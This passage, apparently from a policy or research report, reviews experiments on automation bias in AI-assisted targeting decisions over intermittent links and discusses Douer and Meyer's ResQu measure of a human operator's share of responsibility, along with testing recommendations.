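The task resembles snapshot approval in that a person sees an overhead picture, receives a machine's opinion, and decides whether to kill without learning the result. But the mark, which was the decisive evidence, had disappeared by the time participants had to answer. Studying the picture again could not help them, whereas an operator who doubts a label can look at the launcher again. The results therefore apply best to questions that a picture cannot settle, such as whether a man belongs to an armed group. The participants were also untrained, no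 lives were at stake, and the software was right only half the time. No military would knowingly field such software. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not try to model real targeting procedures.

### Cadets who disregarded the labels

Australian researchers tested officer cadets in August and September 2024, giving them evidence they could check. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues describe the experiment in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre. Each cadet played a gunner protecting colleagues with a remotely controlled weapon from 500 metres away. The cadets watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

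In one series of clips, a person in military or civilian clothing pulled out a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman held a gun or a phone. Some clips had a correct text label like those added by image-recognition software, some had a wrong label, and some had none.

The first 54 cadets made the right decision 77.6 percent of the time, and the labels had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that the cadets could see the clips too clearly to need labels, so they darkened and blurred them for another 27 cadets. Accuracy fell to 69.4 percent, but the labels still had no significant effect.

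The cadets probably differed from Holbrook's participants because they could catch the machine's mistakes. About half the labels were wrong, and many cadets said they stopped trusting the software after the first error. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how people would treat software that is right 95 percent of the time and gives them little reason to doubt it. The second group was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. For the blurred clips, respondents said in 45 percent of their answers about wrong labels that the label had harmed the decision.

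The cadets ignored the machine but still judged poorly. The camera had an unusual shape, and many mistook it for a weapon. When a person in military clothing held the camera and the label was wrong, the researchers' statistical model gives a 68 percent chance that a cadet would wrongly shoot that person in the clear clips and an 80 percent chance in the blurred ones. The model showed no significant benefit from a correct label.

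Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the cadets hesitated to shoot, but their model suggests the opposite, at least for the clips with the camera. For the clear clips, they report 96.1 percent accuracy for withholding fire and 68.9 percent for shooting. These figures fit the model if they give the share of each type of decision that was correct, which would mean that nearly a third of the shots were at someone without a weapon.

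Most cadets were confident even when they were wrong, and confidence was higher for blurred clips than for clear ones. A commander therefore can't count on operators to report that a picture is too poor to judge.

### What training and knowledge of AI change

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants told friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

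People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with somewhat more and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a case of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The low figure for experts is uncertain, because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both questions about AI correctly. The study does show that skill at the task matters. After AI advice, people with a perfect practice score changed their answers 18 percent of the time, while those who got every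 practice aircraft wrong changed theirs over 25 percent of the time.

In May 2025 researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. Counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups raises these rates to 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

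The cadets changed their answers more often for a well-tested adviser (8.5 percent of the time) than for one still in testing (4.6 percent), while the public treated the two almost alike. On balance, cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed. Those beliefs fit the difference in behaviour, because deferring to a machine makes sense only if you think it is more accurate than you are.

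This is encouraging evidence that future officers can resist bad advice, but it does not show that military training is the reason. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets scored far better during practice (77 percent against 52 percent) and knew more about AI, although neither factor statistically explained the gap between the groups. The cadets also judged only ten aircraft, without the stress of combat.

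Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and they interpret this as algorithm aversion. The figure is probably too high, because they count every unchanged answer as a rejection and seem to include rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, which is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 = 519).

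Rejecting a machine's correct advice can kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, disregarded the identification.

The experiment also left out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gives no warning. A snapshot may arrive with the note "no people detected", and an operator who trusts the note may not look for people.

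### Short viewing times and tired operators

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 American adults whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system, and then answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

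The system's help improved accuracy at every viewing time, and most when time was short. But when the system was wrong, people did worse with it than without it. It was wrong on only six of the 78 pairs, two at each viewing time, so the experiment gives only a rough picture of how people handle its errors. In an earlier version with an easier set of faces, the differences were not statistically significant.

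On average, people with the system's help were less accurate than the system alone, because they also overruled some of its correct verdicts. This average can be misleading for weapons. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, eight of them wrong, and an operator rejects 15 of the right ones and three of the wrong ones. The share of correct decisions falls from 92 to 80 percent, but the number of wrong attacks falls from eight to five. Whether the operator is worth having depends on how much worse it is to attack civilians than to miss a military target.

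A link that opens briefly can create the same time pressure. In six minutes at 50 kilobits per second, a weapon can send 150 pictures of 15 kilobytes. An operator who wants to answer them all before the link closes has 2.4 seconds for each, close to the shortest viewing time in the face experiment. At 20 seconds per picture, the operator would need 50 minutes, and the answers would have to wait for the next contact.

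Fatigue also matters, because operators may work through the night. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* describes an experiment on detecting undersea threats. Automatic cues that pointed out possible targets did not improve detection when participants were alert, but detection with the cues held steady as they tired. Tired participants also became more confident in their false alarms. A weapon operator affected in the same way would be more confident about attacking the wrong thing.

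None of these experiments measured how a link's bandwidth or delay affects the quality of lethal decisions. The Australian researchers came closest by blurring their clips, but their cadets still had 20 seconds of moving video. Cropping, compression, missing surroundings and an answer that arrives 20 minutes late may each affect judgment differently, and anyone applying the results to a sparse link has to guess at all of these effects.

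### Remedies and their costs

Researchers and designers have proposed several ways to make operators rely less on the machine. The table shows roughly how much time each one takes, assuming 20 seconds per picture, 15 kilobytes per picture and a link of 2.4 kilobits per second.

| Remedy | Operator's time | Data over the link |
|---|---|---|
| Answer before seeing the label | A few seconds per picture | None, because the command post can hide the label |
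| One planted false target for every ten real requests | 10 percent more pictures to judge | None, if the command post stores them |
| A limit on requests per hour | Saves 20 seconds for each request dropped | Saves 50 seconds for each request dropped |
| 200 characters of reasons | A few seconds to read | 0.7 seconds |
| A second picture to resolve a doubt | 20 seconds | 50 seconds |

#### Answering before the machine

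An operator who must judge a target before seeing the machine's label cannot copy it, but may still defer to it afterwards. Many participants in the drone, aircraft and face experiments did defer to the machine, although all of them had answered first. The experiments had no group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much more people would have deferred in that case. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study in which forcing people to think before accepting an AI's suggestions reduced overreliance, but that study was about planning healthy meals, so it only weakly supports using the method with weapons.

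Snapshot approval makes this remedy harder to apply. The weapon sends only pictures of things that its software takes for targets, so the operator can infer the software's classification from the arrival of a picture. Hiding the words "missile launcher, 90 percent" helps a little, especially if the operator has to name the object instead of clicking "yes". To prevent the inference, the command post would have to mix in pictures of harmless objects.

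#### Planted false targets

Airport software already does something similar, inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage to keep screeners alert and test them. In a 2005 laboratory study of simulated baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed about 7 percent of the objects they were looking for when half the images contained one, and about 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. A weapon operator has to spot the mistaken proposals when most may be right, and planting mistakes would make them less rare.

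This evidence does not prove that planting test pictures among real ones would improve decisions about attacks. An operator who suspects that a real picture is a test may approve it too lightly. The planted pictures also have to resemble the software's mistakes, such as a tractor mistaken for a launcher, because an operator can learn to spot easy fakes without getting better at catching those mistakes. The software must also ensure that approving a planted target never sends an order to a weapon.

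#### Fewer requests

In the missile simulations and the face experiment, people judged worse when they were busy or hurried. This is the case for limiting requests, though none of these studies tested an hourly limit. The slow link in the table already limits requests because it can carry only 72 pictures an hour, which an operator would need 24 minutes to judge. On a faster link that opens for six minutes, a limit of 17 requests would leave about 20 seconds for each.

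Militaries are moving away from careful review and toward speed. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven software, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A commander who has just gained that speed will not want to slow down for careful review.

If a weapon needs approval for each attack, a limit on requests leaves some targets unattacked. If it attacks unless a person vetoes, a limit on notices alone would be dangerous because the weapon could attack targets nobody had heard about, so the limit would have to apply to the attacks themselves.

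#### Reasons for doubt

A confidence score takes one byte to send, but it may not help much. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. A program recommended one and was right 75 percent of the time. For half the students, it also labeled its recommendations "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

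The confidence information had no overall benefit. When the program reported lower confidence, students rejected more of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice and took longer to decide. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier study of pilots, many of whom did the opposite of what an aid advised whenever it reported low confidence. A weapon operator who did this would refuse every target proposed with low confidence. That would protect bystanders, but a fixed threshold in the software could do the same without a person.

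In half the missions, students could see which conditions the program took into account and how it predicted those conditions would affect each vehicle. With these explanations, they used its advice more accurately, decided faster and felt less burdened. But in other studies, explanations have sometimes made people more willing to accept advice, including wrong advice.

The students saw reasons for a recommendation, not reasons to doubt it. For a snapshot, a list of doubts might read "rear of vehicle hidden; similar to a grain truck; last seen 40 seconds ago". It would show the operator where to look and would take very little data to send. But the software can list only the problems it has detected. If it has missed people standing beside the vehicle, they will not be on the list, and the operator's best chance of finding them is still to examine the picture.

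## Measuring the person's share of the decision

Experiments on automation bias measure how often people change their answers and how often they are right. They don't measure how much of the final outcome the person determined, which is what a rule about human control is meant to protect. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have proposed a numerical measure of this share, based on Shannon's information theory.

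### Entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, the most that an outcome with two possibilities can have. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. One that lands heads nine times out of ten has about 0.47 bits, because anyone who always guesses heads will usually be right. If one of two possibilities has probability p, the entropy is

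H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

*Conditional entropy*, written H(Z|Y), is the uncertainty about Z that remains on average for someone who knows Y. If Z is whether it rains tomorrow and Y is the forecast, H(Z|Y) ranges from zero, for a forecast that is always right, to the full uncertainty about rain, for a forecast that is unrelated to the weather.

### The ResQu model

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the person's share of causal responsibility as

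Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the final action. The Y terms are the machine's sensor readings (Y₁ to Yₘ), its analysis of them (Yₐ) and the action it selects (Yₛ). The person's share is zero if the Y terms are enough to predict the final action every time, and one if they don't help to predict it at all.

For a weapon that classifies objects and leaves the last word to a person, the definition reduces to

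Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

where Y is the machine's classification, X is the person's choice and H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two together.

Suppose a machine examines 100 objects and proposes ten as targets. The person approves nine, and the weapon attacks those nine.

1. The weapon attacks 9 percent of the objects, so the entropy of the outcome is about 0.44 bits.
2. The outcome is certain for the 90 objects that the machine did not propose. Each proposed object has a 90 percent chance of an attack, which is 0.469 bits of uncertainty. Averaged over all 100 objects, 0.1 × 0.469, or about 0.047 bits, remain.
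3. The person's share is 0.047/0.44, or about 11 percent.

The second form of the definition gives the same answer. An object can be unproposed (90 cases), proposed and approved (nine), or proposed and refused (one), so H(X,Y) = 0.516. Subtracting H(Y) = 0.469 leaves 0.047. Two later papers on the model misprint the H(Y) in the numerator as H(X), which would give 18 percent here.

Suppose the person stops looking at the pictures and approves five of the ten at random. The weapon attacks 5 percent of the objects, so the entropy of the outcome is 0.29 bits. Each proposal has an even chance of approval, so 0.1 bits remain once the proposals are known. The person's share rises to about 35 percent, triple what it was, although the person no longer exercises any judgment.

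Operators with the same share can differ greatly in judgment. Suppose two operators each review 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong, and each refuses 100. The first examines the pictures and refuses 35 wrong proposals and 65 right ones, so 15 wrong attacks go through. The second refuses at random and catches about five wrong proposals, so about 45 wrong attacks go through. Both have a share of 11 percent. An operator who approves everything has a share of zero, whether he studied every picture and agreed or looked at none.

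The formula also needs an adjustment for an intermittent link. Douer and Meyer assume that no information gets lost inside the system, so they attribute to the person any uncertainty that the machine's part doesn't explain. Suppose an operator approves all ten proposals without looking, and the messages in both directions get through 64 percent of the time. The proposal no longer reliably predicts the attack, so the formula gives the operator a 27 percent share, all of it due to radio failures. The share returns to zero if the formula treats the state of the link as known.

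According to the 2018 paper, a person may have the same share of the decision whether a weapon needs their approval or they can veto it, because they have the same information and the same choice in both cases. This holds only while every message arrives, because the default rule decides when one doesn't.

### What the model predicts

Douer and Meyer also calculated the share of the decision that a perfectly rational operator would have. In their model, a person or machine takes a reading of each object, and targets give higher readings on average than harmless objects. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. A detector that is equally accurate on targets and harmless objects classifies 69 percent of each correctly at a sensitivity of 1, and 87 percent at 2.3.

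A rational operator gives more weight to the better detector. In an example where a fifth of the objects are targets, the operator's share of the decision falls below 20 percent once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and it is close to zero when the machine is three times as sensitive. If the two are equally good, the operator's share is 40 to 60 percent when both are accurate and 60 to 80 percent when both are poor, since a poor machine adds little to what the operator can see.

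The person's share of the decision also depends on their values. An operator may consider a wrong attack much worse than the designers did when they set the machine's threshold for proposing a target. That operator has reason to discount the machine's proposals even if the machine is more sensitive. With a machine three times as sensitive as the person, the person's share rises from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent when the person's and the machine's thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten.

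Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", and that people will contribute less as machines improve. These conclusions follow for the task in their model, sorting objects into targets and everything else, but less clearly for proportionality, where the operator also needs to know the target's military value and who is nearby. A machine can be far better than a person at recognizing launchers but have no information about a truce.

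### Theoretical, measured and perceived shares

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions on 60 students who played factory inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items had longer rectangles on average, but their lengths overlapped with those of good items. A red or green square showed how a machine had classified the item. The student then accepted or rejected it and learned at once whether the decision was correct.

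Half the students did an easy version of the task, with little overlap, and half did a hard one. Everyone worked through 100 items with an accurate machine and 100 with a poor one, and the first 50 of each were mainly for practice. In a second experiment, 30 other students did the hard task with two accurate machines. One was set to miss almost no defects, so only about half of its alarms were right.

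The theoretical share in the table is what a rational person would have, and the measured share comes from the students' choices. For the perceived share, students rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

| Person | Machine | Theoretical | Measured | Perceived (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
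| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Poor (second experiment) | Accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Poor (second experiment) | Accurate, many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The theory predicted well except where a poor inspector had an accurate machine with the ordinary setting. These students should have followed the machine nearly always, but they overestimated their own ability and kept a share of over 40 percent. Their decisions had an effective sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the machine, so they would have done better by copying the colored square every time. The participants in Holbrook's drone experiment made the opposite mistake by deferring to random advice.

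Across the six group averages, theoretical and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98, so the theory puts the conditions in nearly the right order. But a correlation can be that high even when one prediction is 12 percent and the measured share is 46 percent. Measured and perceived shares had a correlation of 0.94, so the students had a fairly good sense of how much they contributed. They seem to have based that sense mostly on their opinion of the machine, and less on what they had done with it. An operator who overrates the software might therefore underrate his own influence.

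The participants were students, mostly in engineering, who judged rectangles and got immediate feedback. An operator on a sparse link may wait hours to learn what an attack hit, or never find out, so he would have a much weaker basis for judging the machine or himself.

### When person and machine see the same picture

In their predictions for weapons, Douer and Meyer assume that the person and the machine observe unrelated properties of an object, such as its appearance and its radio emissions. Snapshot approval doesn't meet this assumption because the operator looks at a crop from the same camera image that the software has already classified. Whatever causes the software to misclassify an object may also mislead the operator.

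Suppose 5 percent of the software's proposals are wrong and the operator catches 70 percent of the wrong ones. The operator then wrongly approves 0.05 × 0.3, or 1.5 percent, of all proposals. Now suppose the software and operator are the same, but the mistakes come from the image itself, because a tarpaulin gives a grain truck the outline of a launcher. If the operator catches only 20 percent of these mistakes, the share rises to 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 percent. In 1,000 proposals, the operator approves 40 wrong attacks instead of 15.

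The model's own mathematics shows how quickly shared errors remove the benefit of a second observer. If a machine with a sensitivity of 2.3 and a person with a sensitivity of 1 make independent errors, the best possible combination of their readings has a sensitivity of √(2.3² + 1²), or about 2.5. If their errors have a correlation ρ, the square of the combined sensitivity is

(2.3² + 1² − 2ρ × 2.3 × 1) / (1 − ρ²)

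At a correlation of 0.43, this comes to 2.3², so the person adds nothing to the machine. (At still higher correlations the formula rises again, because a perfect calculator could use the person's reading to subtract the shared error from the machine's. No operator does this by eye.)

Better software at the command post cannot restore information about the scene that the snapshot lost. Suppose two scenes, one with a child behind the truck and one without, produce exactly the same compressed picture. Any program that works only from that picture must treat both scenes alike, so it cannot tell which one is real. Information theorists call the general result the *data processing inequality*. Sharpening can still help an operator notice detail that is in the file, and a program trained on other pictures can estimate what such scenes usually contain, but neither adds evidence about this scene.

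New evidence has to come from a source other than the camera already in use, such as a second drone or a report to headquarters that a convoy of farm vehicles left a nearby village at noon. That short report could help the operator more than another 15 kilobytes from the same camera.

Douer and Meyer illustrate the extreme case with an example from Horowitz and Scharre, in which an operator in a closed room presses a button to authorize an attack whenever a light comes on. The weapon cannot fire without him, but he has no information except the light, so his share of the decision is practically zero.

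### Small shares and full blame

A share near zero does not determine who should answer for a mistake. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor signals that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About one signal in 4,000 is wrong, and the detergent then ruins the milk still in the container.

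Flushing a full container costs an average of 5,040 shekels, while climbing up to check an empty one costs 750 shekels in lost production. Operators thought they could correctly recall whether a container was full about 90 percent of the time, but the sensor is so reliable that they should flush when it signals, even if they suspect an error. The best policy is always to obey the signal, which makes the operator's share of the decision zero.

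The researchers described a case in which an operator obeyed a false signal and 2,000 litres of milk went to waste. A control-room operator considered the action mostly correct. The shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar ratings. These are the opinions of five people in one factory, but they show how a person whose share of the decision is zero can get all the blame. Madeleine Elish, a researcher on technology and society, calls people in this position "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

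The zero also depends on how much worse a wrong flush is than a needless check. With milk, a wrong flush costs about seven times as much. By the factory's figures, an operator who suspects an error should check only if the ratio exceeds about 440. If the mistake were an attack on a family and the check a delayed strike on a truck, many people would set the ratio well above 440, and the rational operator would no longer obey every signal.

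A rare refusal can matter morally while barely affecting the measure, because entropy depends on how often the person changes the outcome, not on what was at stake. If the machine proposes a tenth of all objects and the operator refuses one proposal in a thousand, the person's share is about 0.2 percent, even if each refusal saves a busload of people. The measure also fails when the outcome never varies. Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false missile warning, would have reported no attack whether the system was quiet or showed five missiles. The entropy of that outcome is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero and the share is undefined.

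Investigators also cannot judge a single event from averages. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two other measures for accident inquiries. The first estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. It compares the probability that a rational person would reach using all the evidence with the probabilities based on the machine's evidence alone and on the person's own observation alone. The second rates how reasonable the action was, from zero to one, given the probability based on all the evidence and how serious each possible mistake would be.

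In their example, a machine reports a signal (for a weapon, a target). The probability that the signal is real is 72 percent on the machine's evidence and 1 percent on the person's own observation. Combined, the two give 8 percent, so the person rejects the report, but the signal turns out to be real. By the first measure, the person supplied 79 percent of the information. By the second, the decision to reject the report scores 1, the maximum, even though the example treats a missed signal as worse than a false alarm. The person acted reasonably but was wrong, and if an inquiry looked only at the outcome, operators would learn to follow the machine.

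Both measures cover only the moment of the decision, but people may also be answerable for earlier choices. A commander decides where to send the weapon, which targets it may propose and how long an approval lasts. Once those choices are programmed into the weapon, the ResQu formula counts them as part of the machine. A commander who draws the map for a drone that then attacks without a link has a share of zero in each attack, although every attack depends on the map. If he knew that the software confused tractors with launchers and still allowed attacks in a farming district, it would be hard to excuse him just because he made no decision at the time of the attack.

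An operator can also have a small share by choice. Under the formula, an operator who could have checked a picture but approved it without looking has the same share as one who received nothing he could check. A court should distinguish between them, because in the second case the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the scheme or ordered its use.

### What a test should record

A very high approval rate is still a useful warning. If operators approve 999 of every 1,000 proposals, someone should find out whether the software is excellent or the operators have stopped checking the proposals. To do that, testers need to know the right answer for each proposal, which they can arrange on a test range or in a simulation. A test of a sparse-link scheme should record at least the following.

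| Record | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Errors caught | The share of wrong proposals that the person refuses, with mistakes visible in the picture counted separately from those the picture hides |
| Right targets refused | The share of correct proposals that the person refuses |
| Decision time | The time from the arrival of the complete picture to the answer, along with the number of requests waiting |
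| Age of information | The time from the taking of the picture to the simulated impact |
| Outcome when messages fail | What the weapon does after each lost or late message, and what the operator believes it has done |

The first two measures should be considered together, because an operator can catch every error by refusing every proposal. The wrong proposals should resemble the software's real mistakes, as with planted false targets. Otherwise, testers may measure a catch rate of 70 percent for a scheme whose true rate is 20 percent.

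Testers also need to replay the same proposals with automatic approval, to see how many wrong attacks and how many right ones the person prevented. They need to give comparable operators live video of the same scenes, to see how much of the remaining error comes from the link. The ResQu model isn't enough by itself for this second comparison, because it leaves out time and assumes that the behavior of people and machines stays constant. That assumption fails when operators tire or links change, so testers should keep results separate for the first and eighth hours, and for fast and slow links.

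Such a test has to be large. If 5 percent of 1,000 proposals are wrong, operators get 50 chances to catch an error, and a measured catch rate of 70 percent could easily be off by 13 points in either direction. Narrowing the margin to five points takes about 320 wrong proposals, or some 6,500 proposals in all. Judging that many pictures at 20 seconds each would take 36 hours. Testers could save time by including a higher share of wrong proposals, but the baggage-screening research suggests that people miss fewer objects when those objects are more common, so the test would overstate how often operators catch errors in actual use.

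The test should also interrupt the link in the pattern the military expects in use, such as six seconds of contact in every minute or six minutes in every hour. Testers should count wrong attacks separately for when the link is up and when it is down. The conditions in which a scheme does not work well may make up only 10 percent of a quiet exercise but most of a battle.
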